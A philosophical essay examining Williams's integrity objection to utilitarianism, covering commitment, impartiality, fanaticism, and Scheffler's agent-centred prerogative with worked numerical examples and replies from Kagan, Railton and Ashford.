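1. Nobody can have a commitment to a project while regarding it impartially or as dispensable.
2. Anyone who accepts utilitarianism regards all projects impartially and as dispensable.
3. So nobody who accepts utilitarianism can have commitments.

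People regard a project impartially when they don't value it more just because it is their own. They regard it as dispensable if they treat outcomes in which they give it up, or act seriously against it, as alternatives worth considering. This reading stays close to the text, because Williams asked how a man could "come to regard" what he had built his life around as one dispensable satisfaction among others, and that is a question about what the man can think.

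The first premise is the weak one, and one problem is what it implies about impartiality. A supporter of a small football club can admit that other clubs' supporters have hopes just as important as his without seeming disloyal. But he would be an odd supporter if he decided every Saturday which club to cheer for by working out where one more voice would do the most good. People can give their projects a special place in their lives while believing that those projects have no special importance in the world, but this is hard if they have to act on that belief in every decision.

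Dispensability is harder. Venkatesh imagines that Satan will inflict untold suffering on humanity unless you give up your project. Anyone who refused even then would be a dangerous fanatic, so Williams can't have meant that committed people never conceive of giving up their projects. Venkatesh's solution is that commitments ordinarily limit which options a person will consider. The older chemist's offer disturbs George because he has to think about something he had always taken as settled. A utilitarian would not be disturbed in this way, because nothing is ever settled under her method.

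Seeing a commitment as dispensable in principle does not seem to destroy it. Suppose a friend tells you that she would let you drown if this were the only way to save a million people. She is still your friend. But if she would let you drown to save two strangers from losing a leg each, because she had added up the harms, you would have reason to doubt the friendship. Friendship depends on what it would take for her to abandon you and on how often she checks whether that point has come.

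Williams's own work supports this. In "Ethical Consistency" he discussed Agamemnon, the commander in Greek legend who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before a goddess will let his fleet sail to Troy. Marshall emphasizes that, on Williams's account, Agamemnon's obligation to his daughter is as strong after he decides to kill her as it was before. If Agamemnon's commitment can survive that decision, Nora's commitment to the dictionary can surely survive her admitting that something might one day justify giving it up.

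The premise becomes more plausible if it says only that a committed person would not give up her project for just any slightly better alternative. But then the second premise has to say that a utilitarian would. In theory a very small gain is enough, since by the utilitarian standard 101 units are better than 100. In practice Nora could decide to reconsider her life's work only if something drastic happened, on the grounds that reviewing it every term would make her miserable and the dictionary worse. Harry Frankfurt went further, suggesting that a utilitarian might be so sure her project would never reduce well-being that she never thought of dropping it. Venkatesh doubts that anyone could be justified in such certainty, but Nora's policy doesn't require it.

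Williams was right that a utilitarian who followed a policy like hers would still have to watch for signs of an exceptional case. But parents who love their work also stay alert for a call from their child's school, and most manage to do both. Psychologists would have to establish how much watching a person can do before she stops caring wholeheartedly. Neither Williams nor Venkatesh offers evidence about this, so the psychological reading is less secure than it seems.

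Even if utilitarians can't have commitments, they might not mind. Williams hinted at a worse difficulty, which is that people need commitments to be happy, so utilitarians would have to both want and forbid them. Venkatesh replies with a world borrowed from Derek Parfit, in which people have only muzak and potatoes. They prefer muzak to silence and potatoes to gruel, but have no deep attachment to either. A utilitarian would know to give them more of both. Utilitarianism therefore makes sense in a world without commitments, however dismal.

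It might also be best for one person to do without commitments even if it would be terrible if everyone did. Venkatesh takes an example from Fred Feldman in which a child falls through the ice in the middle of a pond surrounded by adults. The ice will hold one rescuer but not two. If you know that nobody else will go, you should go, even though it would be a disaster if everybody did. Similarly, one person without commitments might do a great deal of good among people who are busy with theirs.

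Venkatesh therefore accepts the conclusion and advises utilitarians to do the same. He suspects that commitment is less attractive than Williams supposed, because our projects depend on other people's. Nora can't record the language unless its speakers give her their time. If an old woman fell ill halfway through an interview and Nora would not consider putting down her notebook, she would fail the woman and probably would not serve the language either.

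### The point of view of the universe

On the most radical reading, the utilitarian demand is absurd because it makes no sense. The Stanford entry sums up the objection as the claim that agency always belongs to a particular person, and that nobody can be impartial in the way utilitarians require. If everyone's only project were maximizing well-being, there would be no separate agents, just one large agent with many bodies, like a swarm of bees.

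The argument for this comes mainly from *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), where Williams distinguished thinking about what is true from thinking about what to do. Thomas explains the difference. If an engineer asks whether a bridge will hold, it hardly matters that she is the one asking. The answer is the same for everybody, so other engineers' conclusions bear directly on hers. If she asks whether to spend her life building bridges, her answer will be something she does, and it will come partly from her own desires. She can step back and reflect on those desires without having to make her decision fit with everyone else's.

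Hare had proposed as a model what Thomas calls the World Agent, an idealized being who impartially adds up everyone's concerns and acts on the result. Williams thought that people who tried to think in this detached way would lose the position from which they made decisions. He asked whether thinking this way would "leave anyone in particular for me to be."

He traced this ambition to the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who had written of "the point of view of the universe", a phrase Williams called memorably absurd. In a later essay on Sidgwick, he considered a theorist who tries to adopt this point of view, if only for a while, and assign a value to everything in his own character. Nora would have to score her love of the language, her loyalty to her sister and her sense of fairness by their effects. Williams objected that she can't see these dispositions merely as devices for producing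 good results, because they give her life meaning. He also argued that no one can step completely outside herself and evaluate her whole character at once, since she would have left behind everything she cares about.

The first objection also applies to more relaxed utilitarians, who would let Nora live by her commitments and justify them from outside. In a passage Thomas quotes, Williams says that dispositions will have the effects the theory relies on only if the agent "sees the world from the point of view of that character". For example, Nora's sister would probably notice if Nora loved her because loving sisters tends to increase total utility.

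The second objection is less damaging than it looks, because Nora does not have to step back from all her commitments at once. This year she can ask whether the dictionary is worth the burden it puts on her sister, and rely on her love for her sister in answering. Next year she can ask whether she does too much for her sister. In time she could examine each of her commitments in the light of the others, possibly including a concern for people in general. A utilitarian might accept this method, but it gives him no reason why general benevolence should always take priority.

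Ordinary impartiality is a bigger problem for this reading. People ask "How would you like it?" without claiming to take the point of view of the universe, and Williams needed some notion of impartiality himself. The Stanford entry suggests that he could accept impartiality as one ethical consideration among others, with no fixed rank, and object only when utilitarians derive everything else from it. That seems right, but it means that impartial action is intelligible. A nurse in an emergency department may spend eight hours treating patients strictly in order of need, whether she likes them or not, and still be a particular person. At most, a life consisting only of impartial action might not make sense.

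On this reading, the argument is weakest where it moves from the fact that every decision belongs to someone to the claim that the decision must start from that person's other projects. "What shall I do?" is always a first-person question, but "whatever will do the most good" is an intelligible answer, and someone who made doing the most good her own project could give that answer every time.

The Stanford entry connects the objection with another of Williams's views, that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from what she already cares about. If Nora cared nothing for strangers, she might have no reason to teach them bookkeeping. But nearly everybody cares about strangers to some extent, and so has some reason to do what a utilitarian recommends. Marshall, who criticizes a similar argument by Sophie Grace Chappell, thinks Williams did not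 need to deny this. On his interpretation, there may well be reasons to follow an impartial morality, but they don't have the authority to make people ignore the reasons that come from their commitments.

### Whether one commitment can overrule the rest

Marshall builds on this idea of authority. He reads Williams as describing how people with commitments actually deliberate, and as accusing moral theorists of getting it wrong. His example is a diner choosing between schnitzel and carbonara. If the diner only wants a nice meal, he can swap one dish for the other and lose nothing. If he is a vegetarian out of concern for animals, he can't tell himself that he has been good all day and deserves the pork. Marshall thinks that anyone who could reason like that would not have the commitment. This is a little severe, since vegetarians do sometimes give in to bacon and hate themselves afterwards,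 but even they don't think that abstaining earlier in the day makes up for it.

A commitment always deserves consideration in its own right, though it can be overridden and may conflict with another, as Agamemnon's did. A person who accepts utilitarianism has one more commitment, and Marshall sees no reason why it should entitle them to value all the others only for the satisfaction they produce.

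This reading fits the text best. It explains how Williams could agree with the utilitarian's answer in Jim's case and still object to utilitarianism, and why he says we are not primarily "janitors of any system of values, even our own". He wasn't asking Nora to maximize the success of her dictionary instead of well-being.

Marshall's account does less well with George. If the objection shows only that George's opposition to the weapons deserves consideration, he could consider it and still take the job, but Williams thought that taking it would be wrong. Marshall also attributes integrity to anyone whose motives are stable enough for him to count as an agent. It is then hard to see why Williams found integrity admirable, since we don't usually admire people just for having motives that stable.

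The premise most open to attack is that utilitarians have to tell people how to think. A utilitarian could say that Nora may deliberate however she likes, because his theory concerns only which of her acts would be right. Williams replied in 1973 that utilitarians have little interest in judging past acts for their own sake, so the question of what is right matters to them chiefly when someone is deciding what to do. To be of any use to Nora at that moment, they have to tell her which question to ask, and that means telling her how to think.

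But people don't make all their decisions at the moment of action. Nora might use the utilitarian test one Sunday a year to consider what to do with her life, and otherwise work on the dictionary. This seems sensible, and she wouldn't have to watch the college's enrolment figures. But when she lists what the dictionary is worth, she will include the satisfaction it gives her, which was never her reason for working on it.

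## The devoted utilitarian and the devoted fanatic

Unlike George, Jim and Nora, Ruth has no commitments that conflict with what a utilitarian would have her do. At twenty she decided to spend her life making people better off, whoever they might be, and she has never cared as much about anything else. She has worked for a water company, a prison and a vaccine charity, and left each one when she could do more good elsewhere. If she were a chemist and the older man offered her George's job, she would take it to slow the research down, and she would be acting on her deepest conviction.

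Ruth seems to have integrity by Williams's own account, since everything she does comes from what she most cares about. Spencer Carr titled his 1976 reply to Williams "The Integrity of a Utilitarian". Venkatesh thinks Williams set up a false choice in 1973 when he contrasted a man's "own project and decision" with the decision that utilitarian calculation requires. For someone whose own project is utilitarianism, the two decisions are the same. Williams knew such a project was possible, since he had just described one.

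The complaint that Ruth is only a channel for other people's wishes would apply equally to a conference interpreter, and interpreters can love their work. It would be worse if she cared about total happiness but not about the people themselves, so that Bob's pain mattered to her only because it lowered the total. Venkatesh, in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, answers this with an idea from Richard Yetter Chappell, that a utilitarian can care about Bob's happiness and Sally's happiness as separate goods of equal weight, so Ruth needs to consider the total only when she can't help them both.

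This does little to answer the objection in George's case, because utilitarians don't address their principle only to people like Ruth. They think George ought to take the job even though his deepest conviction is against it. Ruth's case shows that a life of utilitarian action can be whole for someone who wants nothing more than to lead it, but George could have that wholeness only by becoming a different person.

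### Whether the project is empty

Williams argued that a project like Ruth's would be "vacuous" unless people also had other projects. In an imaginary town, each person's well-being depends only on the townspeople's average well-being. If the average is 3, everybody has 3, and if it is 50, everybody has 50. Adding up their well-being gives only the trivial result that the total equals itself. Ruth could dig a well or open a clinic there, but neither would improve anyone's well-being, because nobody minds being thirsty or ill.

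Venkatesh quotes Virginia Woolf's portrait of the ideal Victorian woman, the "Angel in the House", who took the leg when there was chicken and sat in any draught. She never had a wish of her own and preferred to sympathize with the wishes of others. Two such women dining together could not divide a chicken, because each would want whatever the other wanted.

The argument is sound, but it proves less than Williams needed. The people in Parfit's world of muzak and potatoes have no commitments, but they have mild preferences that Ruth could work to satisfy. She could also spend her life usefully curing toothache, since people can suffer without having projects. Williams accepted that some of what utilitarians value consists of agreeable experiences that don't satisfy anybody's project, so some of what they want to prevent must consist of disagreeable experiences that don't frustrate anybody's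 project.

The argument also doesn't require Ruth herself to want anything else, because other people have plenty of wants for her to serve. In Feldman's skating example, one adult should go out on the ice to attempt the rescue, although it would be a disaster if they all went. The rescuer has to know that the others will stay where they are. That is hard to know at a pond but easy in Ruth's case, because so few people want to live as she does. If devoted utilitarians became so common that they had nobody left to serve, a new one could do more good by pursuing something else, such as the violin.

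A stranger difficulty arises if a committed person can't regard her project as dispensable. Suppose a psychologist convinces Ruth that she would do more good if she stopped thinking about the general good and became an ordinary, absorbed, rather narrow-minded nurse. Her devotion to the general good then gives her a reason to give up that devotion. In a footnote to *Against commitment*, Venkatesh (2022) notes that being ready to give up the utilitarian project might be part of being committed to it, or might show that nobody can be committed to it. He sets the question aside because people who agree with Williams want room for other commitments anyway.

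The kinder interpretation seems correct. A mother who gives up her baby for adoption because she can't look after the child may be acting from love, and we would not say she had never been committed to the child. Similarly, Ruth is committed to people's well-being, and she can serve it by no longer thinking about it. If she refused to stop because she liked being the one who did the calculating, she would resemble the self-indulgent utilitarian Williams described, who cares mainly about his own caring.

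### Marriage on utilitarian terms

The psychologist's advice is at least partly plausible. Venkatesh points out that people usually know their own needs better than a stranger's and can meet them more easily, and that someone who develops her talents can do more good later. A sensible utilitarian would therefore spend much of her time on her own projects. Two-level utilitarians use this idea to answer Williams. Hare thought people should mostly act on good dispositions without calculating, and use utilitarian reasoning in a "cool hour" to decide which dispositions to have.

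Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, tried to show how someone could live like this without deceiving himself. He described a tennis player whose obsession with winning stops him playing his best. On a professional's advice, the player devotes himself to the game, comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake, and plays better. He never hides from himself that he wants to win, and he would have dropped the new approach if it had failed, but he doesn't think about that while he plays.

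Railton's moral example is Juan, who loves his wife Linda and does things for her because they mean a lot to him. A friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping. Juan replies that it is a better world when people can have marriages like his, and that those who try to save the world by themselves tend to burn out. He ordinarily acts for Linda's sake, but he would try to lead a different sort of life if he thought this one was morally indefensible. (Railton counted knowledge, autonomy and several other things as good in themselves, so he was a consequentialist but not a utilitarian. A utilitarian Juan could have the same structure of motives.)

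Williams had already argued in 1973 that this kind of compromise is unstable. Smart treated moral rules as rules of thumb that save time. Williams compared them to a gas company's practice of leaving small billing errors alone because stopping the process to correct them would cost more than the errors. But once somebody has noticed an error, the work of finding it is already done, and there is no point in letting it stand. If Juan's devotion to Linda worked like this, he would have to leave the house whenever he noticed that he could do more good elsewhere that evening. But for his marriage to do as much good as it does, he must sometimes notice this and stay at home.

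A utilitarian can accept that and say that Juan has a good disposition which occasionally leads him to act wrongly. Williams thought utilitarians would find it hard to stop making such concessions once they started. If it is best that people love their spouses without calculating, it may also be best that they keep promises, defend their friends and make music without calculating. Perhaps it is even best that hardly anyone believes in utilitarianism. He imagined an enlightened government that lets a community with magical beliefs keep living in its own way, and secretly televises the results so that everyone else will remain utilitarian. Many of the community's acts would be right by utilitarian standards, although no one inside would think so for utilitarian reasons and nearly everyone outside would think them wrong. Williams said that if utilitarians ask only that the world go as well as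 possible, and have no view about how anyone should think, their position is no longer worth calling utilitarianism.

Juan has not retreated that far. He does think about whether his life is defensible, and he could repeat in front of Linda everything he told his friend. Norcross likewise holds in *Consequentialism and commitment* (1997) that a consequentialist can reflect on her theory and still have genuine commitments to people, because the standard that makes acts right need not be the method she uses to choose them.

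Others think the condition Juan places on his marriage already damages it. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that what a relationship is depends partly on the conditions that govern it, so Juan can have the warmest motives and still not be the husband Linda thinks she has. Railton had anticipated a similar objection and replied that a critic has to show that this particular condition would destroy the marriage, since many commitments depend on people's moral character.

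That seems a fair reply for Juan as Railton describes him. Most people would reconsider a marriage if they found that it made them complicit in something terrible, and few spouses would be hurt to learn this. But "morally defensible" is a much less demanding standard than "best". By the utilitarian standard, Juan should leave if another life open to him would do even slightly more good, after counting Linda's misery and his own. He can reflect calmly on his marriage because he expects to conclude that he should stay. He would have more trouble reassuring Linda if he were a gifted surgeon, desperately needed in poor countries, and she could not go with him.

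### Doing without commitment

Venkatesh argues that nobody, utilitarian or not, should have commitments in Williams's sense. He objects to refusing to treat giving up a marriage, career or political cause as a real option, but not to marriages, careers or causes themselves. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, which includes a chapter against commitment, he thanks his partner for showing him "the joys of a kind of commitment" that he endorses wholeheartedly.

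Venkatesh begins with how much our projects depend on other people. A birdwatcher needs binoculars and a warm coat, which strangers made. He also needs, as Raz observed, a society that recognizes birdwatching as a pastime, because without one he would only be looking at birds. Venkatesh then argues that several moral principles less demanding than utilitarianism require people who depend on others in this way to regard their projects as dispensable. One concerns rescuing people from danger. Another is that if we use other people's work or bodies for our projects, we should sometimes be prepared to give up those projects for their sake.

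He bases the second of these on Parfit's example of a gangster who regards everyone outside his family as a tool. During an earthquake, the gangster uses a stranger's body to save his own child, and the stranger suffers a minor injury. Parfit thought the act was not wrong but the attitude was, because the gangster would have done the same even if it had killed the stranger.

Venkatesh takes a further principle from Iris Marion Young, who held that everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust system shares responsibility for reforming it. Someone who lives for fashion may be helping to sustain sweatshops. If she campaigns seriously for a fairer clothing industry, she has to accept that her success might end fashion as she knows it.

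These principles are attractive but easy to satisfy. A committed person could satisfy the principle about using others by being willing to stop if her project would do them severe and irreparable damage. She could still be committed to the project, as Nora could. A utilitarian, however, would give up her project for a slight gain in total utility. Venkatesh considers revising the definition of commitment to reflect this difference, but thinks this would turn Williams's objection into the more general complaint that utilitarians act for the wrong reasons, though that may be the better complaint.

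Following Railton, he also argues that commitment can cut us off from other people. A person who won't let questions arise about what he is doing loses touch with everyone outside his own circle. Railton added that people often acquire their ground projects when young, from a particular family, class or culture, and that they give up some of their autonomy if they never examine those projects.

### The fanatic

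Anton has spent thirty years trying to rid his country of a minority he believes is poisoning it. He lives in two rooms and has turned down money and promotion. When his brother hid a family from the police, Anton reported him and wept. He takes no pleasure in cruelty or in his own importance. Hare imagined an even purer fanatic in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), a Nazi so sincere that he would want to be killed if he turned out to be Jewish.

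A utilitarian would tell Anton to stop. Anton could complain, in Williams's words, that he is being asked to "step aside" from a project he has built his life around, just because other people's projects have affected the sum. In this case, the other people are trying to stay alive. If this complaint counts against utilitarianism when George makes it, it is hard to see why it shouldn't when Anton does. Both men act from what they most deeply care about, and both say "I cannot". Raz's remark about "the accident of the agent's own projects" applies fully here, since Anton might have had George's projects if he had grown up in a different house.

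One response is to deny that Anton has integrity. As Christian Miller's encyclopedia entry *Integrity* explains, philosophers disagree about what integrity is. Some see it as consistency, some connect it with identity, and some think it involves moral requirements. Anton can have integrity on the first two views and on Williams's. People also ordinarily use the word fairly broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on integrity allows that a person may have it while holding importantly mistaken moral views.

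Defining integrity to exclude Anton would not help Williams anyway. If integrity required acceptable projects, we would need a way to tell which projects are acceptable, and a utilitarian would propose the ones that do the most good. By that standard George's refusal would also show a lack of integrity, and Williams could no longer use integrity to object to the standard.

Williams has a better answer, because he never claimed a general right to pursue one's projects. He thought Jim should probably shoot, whatever Jim's commitments. He said that when a utilitarian tells a committed person that the calculation has already included his satisfaction, this "cannot just by itself be an adequate answer". We can give Anton a different answer by telling him that his victims have done nothing to deserve what he is doing to them, and we can see the force of that without adding up satisfactions.

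The utilitarian has to count Anton's satisfaction in the persecution's favor. Williams remarked that the strict utilitarian's "unblinking accountant's eye" would include the satisfactions of the destructive agent. If the victims lose 5,000 units and Anton gains 3, the persecution totals −4,997, and the utilitarian condemns it almost as strongly as everyone else does. But most people think Anton's pleasure in a successful deportation makes it, if anything, worse rather than very slightly less bad.

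Anton may not care about this answer, and if he cares about nothing else that would lead him to stop, Williams's view of reasons implies that he has no reason to. Many readers find this hard to accept. Williams thought we could still say plenty about such people. If a man treats his wife badly and sees nothing wrong with it, we can still call him selfish or brutal, and we can say much worse of Anton. We can also lock him up, and his victims can defend themselves without his agreement. They have no reason to hesitate because stopping would alienate him from his life's work.

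Anton is a problem for the idea that integrity is admirable. His victims would be much better off if he had less of it. A guard who believes in nothing may let a family through for a gold watch, but Anton's commitment, like George's, is "proof against rewards". Williams said that someone who displays integrity also has the virtues that enable him to act from his deepest motives, and he would have counted courage and self-control among those virtues. They can also serve a bad cause. We can admire courage in general and still wish that a particular murderer were a coward, and the same seems true of integrity. If so, wholeness can't be what justifies George's refusal. It matters both that the conviction is his own and that it is a conviction against gassing people.

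A utilitarian might think this supports their view. George and Anton both refuse to consider certain options, and Anton would be less dangerous if he were willing to consider them. Ruth is always willing to ask whether she should be doing something else, which does protect her from becoming like Anton, but only as far as her figures are right. If someone persuaded her that the minority really was ruining millions of lives, nothing else in her outlook would hold her back. A person who hated cruelty might refuse to go along even if they couldn't find the mistake in the argument.

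### When the two meet

Williams also had an argument about what happens when a strict utilitarian faces an opponent who won't cooperate. Suppose Anton plans to burn a village of fifty people, and Ruth, a strict utilitarian, can prevent it by killing five of his men in their sleep. By her reasoning she should, because fewer people would die. But Anton knows how she reasons, so he strikes earlier and with more men, and she has to plan something worse to stop him. At each stage Ruth takes the least bad step that will prevent a greater disaster. Both can see that the whole series will be terrible, but she can't stop without risking the people she is trying to save.

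Williams concluded that limiting such conflicts requires people who are deeply disposed to refrain from some steps that would prevent the worst outcome, even when they are provoked or when holding back has bad results. If both sides were utilitarians and agreed about what happiness was, they might not need this disposition, but Ruth needs it because Anton is not a utilitarian.

She could reply that this is a utilitarian argument for restraint, and that she will now practise restraint. Williams agreed that the argument was utilitarian. But the restraint works only if Anton can rely on it, and he can't if she will abandon it whenever the figures for a particular night look bad enough. For him to rely on it, she would have to become someone who doesn't decide such things by the figures.

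This seems right about long conflicts between people who can predict each other. It is less clear how firm the restraint should be. Williams wanted a response that falls "firmly and reliably short" of what a utilitarian would require, but he did not want a fixed limit like a pacifist's. But if Ruth may make an exception when enough lives are at stake, Anton will try to find out how many lives are enough.

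## The well-off person in a world of emergencies

Helen plays the cello in a string quartet, which she has wanted to do since she was nine. She also has a degree in mathematics, and an insurance company would pay her several times what she earns from music. If she took the insurance job and gave away most of the salary, charities could use the money to save the lives of children she will never meet.

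Nora's problem with the bookkeeping students might go away if enrolment falls, but Helen's won't, because children will still be dying of preventable diseases next year and the year after. For as long as she plays the cello, she could be saving lives instead. Her evenings off are no easier to defend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, consequentialism implies that it is wrong to watch television if you could do more good at a food bank, and wrong to volunteer at the food bank if you could do even more good delivering medical aid in Africa.

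Williams wrote mostly about people who, on the utilitarian view, must give up a commitment because of somebody else's plans, like the captain's. Scheffler, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), thought the objection should cover more than these cases. For a consequentialist, whether Helen may play depends on the state of the whole world, however it came to be that way, so a bad malaria season can make it wrong for her to play just as easily as a villain can.

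### Scheffler's multiplier

Scheffler's remedy was the agent-centred prerogative, which lets people give their own losses extra weight. He first considered a cruder arrangement that would require people to produce the best results half the time and let them do whatever they liked the other half. He rejected it because it would split each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, whereas integrity requires someone's values and actions to fit together in one personality. It would also put no limits on what people did during the egoistic half.

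The rule he preferred applies all the time. Let P be what someone would like to do. She may do it unless there is an alternative, A, that meets two conditions:

1. A would have a better outcome overall, counting everyone equally.
2. The net loss to others if she does P instead of A is more than M times her own net loss if she does A instead of P.

M is the factor by which she may multiply her own losses. If M is 1, the rule is the same as the consequentialist's, and as M grows, the rule comes closer to egoism. Scheffler did not propose a value for M, and he later said that the appearance of mathematical precision was wholly artificial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses ten as an example.

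Suppose Helen has hoped for years to record the Bach cello suites. The recording would take a whole summer, which she could instead spend earning money for charity. She would lose 1 unit, or one good year, by giving up the recording, and other people would lose 7 units if she made it. A utilitarian would tell her to give it up. If M is 10, her loss counts as 10 units, so she may make the recording. She would have to give it up if other people would lose 11 units.

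The quartet is a bigger problem. Suppose that if she left it, she would lose 10 units over the rest of her life and her audiences would lose 20, but her donations would save twenty children with fifty good years ahead of each, or 1,000 units. The net gain to others would be 980 units. Her own loss, even multiplied by ten, is only 100, so she has to leave.

The same rule applies to George and Jim. Under the figures invented earlier, George's refusal leaves other people 59 units worse off in total. The rival's extra zeal accounts for a loss of 50 and the lost income of George's family for 12, while the rival gains 3. If Jim refuses, nineteen prisoners lose thirty years each.

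| Decision | Agent's loss from the best course | Others' loss if the agent does not take it | Smallest M that permits this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen gives up the recording | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Helen leaves the quartet | 10 | 980 | 98 |
| George takes the job | 5 | 59 | 11.8 |
| Jim shoots, and guilt ruins forty years | 40 | 570 | 14.25 |
| Jim shoots, and is badly shaken | 5 | 570 | 114 |

If M is 10, George has to take the job and Jim has to shoot. If M is 12, George may refuse, but this assumes that all the benefit of his salary goes to his family. Suppose George himself gets 5 of those 12 units, because he sleeps better when he can pay the rent. This cancels out his unhappiness at work, so accepting leaves him no worse off, and he may not refuse whatever the value of M. It is strange that George's right to stay out of weapons research depends on whether he gets any good from his own wages.

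The rule also can't support George's own view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, George thinks it would be wrong to take the job, not merely that he is allowed to refuse it. The prerogative permits people to do less than the best, but it never forbids them to do the best.

In Jim's case, the rule makes permission depend on how badly he would take the killing. If M is 15, he may refuse if shooting would devastate him, but he must shoot if it would hardly trouble him. Asking less of people who would suffer more has some merit. But under this rule, the fact that Jim would be the one killing matters only through its effect on him. The figures would be the same if the captain offered to release all twenty prisoners in return for the death of the woman crossing the square.

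### Kagan's rich uncle

Scheffler's theory departs from consequentialism only by adding the prerogative. It does not include what he called agent-centred restrictions, which forbid certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, even when those acts would have the best results. He thought these restrictions had great intuitive appeal but found them surprisingly hard to justify. If killing is so bad, it is unclear why someone should be forbidden to commit one killing that would prevent five others.

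In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), Kagan objected that a prerogative without restrictions permits too much, because the rule depends only on the size of the losses and not on how they come about. Most of us think we don't have to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, so M must be large enough to let us keep the money. Kagan argued that M must then also be large enough to let us kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000.

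The problem looks even worse with numbers. If $10,000 is worth 1 unit to the nephew and the stranger would live another fifty good years, M has to be at least 50 to let the nephew keep his money. An elderly uncle may have only fifteen good years left, so an M of 15 would permit the murder. Scheffler had also wanted the prerogative to exclude some projects, such as a torturer's. Kagan pointed out that the formula doesn't do this, because it limits only how much other people may lose from a project.

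Scheffler replied in "Prerogatives Without Restrictions", an essay in the revised edition of his book. He first denied that the nephew's two choices involve equal losses. People usually find it harder to part with money they have than to go without money they never had. A murderer also gets fear, shame, the risk of prison and perhaps a ruined character along with his inheritance, so he may well be better off without it. If so, the nephew loses little or nothing by refraining from murder, and multiplying that loss by M makes no difference.

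A nephew with no conscience and a good alibi would escape many of these penalties. Scheffler doubted that such a killing would be in his interest, and also pointed to the effects on everyone else. If people routinely killed for profit, the world would be close to a war of all against all, which is worse than the already bad world we live in, where people don't spend large sums on saving strangers. But he recognized that no single murder has such terrible effects, so this argument supports a general rule against killing for profit better than it supports a judgment about one nephew's act.

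The first part of this reply also fails when the agent has more to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of someone who is permitted to save his own life instead of two strangers. If the rule permits that, it also seems to let him kill two strangers to save himself. However guilty he felt afterwards, he would probably still prefer the guilt to dying. The guilt and the risk of prison also seem to be the wrong explanation, because murdering the uncle is wrong mainly for what it does to the uncle.

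Scheffler's better suggestion was to change the prerogative. In the "no-harm" version, people may give their own interests extra weight only if they don't harm others in pursuing an outcome that isn't the best. Helen may keep her money, but the nephew may not kill for his. Jim could still shoot, because that would produce the best outcome. Scheffler had started with this version in his doctoral dissertation but dropped it because he came to think that any good reason for it would also be a reason for agent-centred restrictions.

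By the revised edition, Scheffler no longer thought so. Rules against harming are easier to teach and obey than requirements to prevent harm, and they fit the way we ordinarily think about who is responsible for what. These are sensible reasons for permitting some suboptimal acts and not others, but they don't show that a harm is wrong when it leads to the best outcome. Scheffler thought this argument had considerable force, though he did not insist that it was conclusive. It does answer Kagan's charge that the theory has to permit the murder of the uncle.

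### One pond after another

The no-harm version does not help Helen keep her place in the quartet, because M would have to be 98 for that. A similar difficulty arises from Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond. Nearly everyone agrees that you should wade in and save the child even if it ruins your clothes, and Singer argued that giving to famine relief is no different in any way that matters. But there is usually only one child in the pond, while someone who saves one life by donating $1,000 can save another with the next $1,000.

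If $1,000 would save someone with fifty good years ahead, and M is 10, Helen has to keep giving until giving another $1,000 would be as bad for her as losing more than five good years. She would have sold the cello long before that. So a multiplier that sounds generous in a single case protects her very little when she faces one case after another.

If we made M much larger, say 1,000, Helen would be allowed to let a child drown in front of her whenever a rescue would make her lose the equivalent of about eighteen good days, as missing an important audition might. Few people would accept that, and it is hard to find one value of M that gives acceptable answers both at the pond and at the bank.

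The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some more flexible rules. M might be larger when more is at stake for the agent, so that she could count a headache five times over and the loss of her legs twenty or thirty times. On the figures above, even thirty would not let Helen stay in the quartet. There might instead be a limit on how much morality can require of someone in a lifetime, but then a person who had reached it could refuse to spend a dollar to save a drowning child. A better idea is for M to rise with what a person has already given up, but never so far that she may ignore someone she could save with almost no sacrifice. This is close to how many people think about giving. But the more we adjust M to fit our judgments about particular cases, the less it can justify them.

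### Does a multiplier protect a commitment?

Suppose M is 100, so Helen may stay in the quartet. Then a billionaire offers to match every donation to the children's charity. Her salary would now save forty children, the loss from her playing rises to 1,980 units, and she has to leave. Her position is the same as Nora's with the bookkeeping students, except that the loss must be larger before she has to give way. Williams's complaint that the argument is over once Nora starts weighing her grief applies equally to someone who gives her own grief a hundred times the weight.

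Scheffler could answer that a large enough multiplier changes how Helen lives. If only a catastrophe could make it wrong for her to play, she can work for years without thinking about the comparison. This is a good answer where catastrophes are rare, but Helen could always save a great many people, so she would always have to be aware of the threshold.

The prerogative also multiplies the value of everything Helen might lose by the same factor, whether it is an evening's television or the quartet. For Williams these differ in kind, because only the quartet is a commitment. Under Scheffler's rule, the only difference is that losing the quartet would be a larger loss, since it matters more to her.

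Scheffler justified the prerogative by people's natural partiality to their own projects. Kagan also objected to this justification, arguing that a tendency to do something is no reason to permit it. He suggested that a defender of the prerogative might appeal instead to the value of commitments and close relationships, though he was not sure this would work. Williams would find that defence more congenial, but it supports a different permission, which would protect Helen's place in the quartet and not her television.

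### Ashford's reply

Scheffler tried to make room for Helen's music by limiting what morality can ask of her. Ashford (2000), in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, argued that in the world as it is, no plausible morality can make that room, and that integrity itself, properly understood, is a reason to accept heavy obligations. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Integrity is valuable only if the way a person sees herself is true to the facts. A life that holds together because she is deceived about it does not have the kind of integrity worth defending.
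2. The relevant facts include her moral obligations. If she sees herself as a decent person, she must actually be meeting them.
3. Any plausible account of those obligations, including Williams's own, requires people to help in emergencies.
4. In the present state of the world there are always emergencies in which a well-off person could help.
5. So on any plausible account her obligations are extremely demanding, and they will conflict with her projects.
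6. This conflict is therefore no special fault of utilitarianism.

The first step is attractive. Suppose a factory owner prides himself on treating his workers well, but his manager hides the injury reports from him. As far as he knows, his actions match his convictions, but nobody would want that kind of integrity. Helen may be in a similar position. She thinks of herself as someone who would never leave a child to die for the sake of a concert, but according to Ashford she may be doing this every season.

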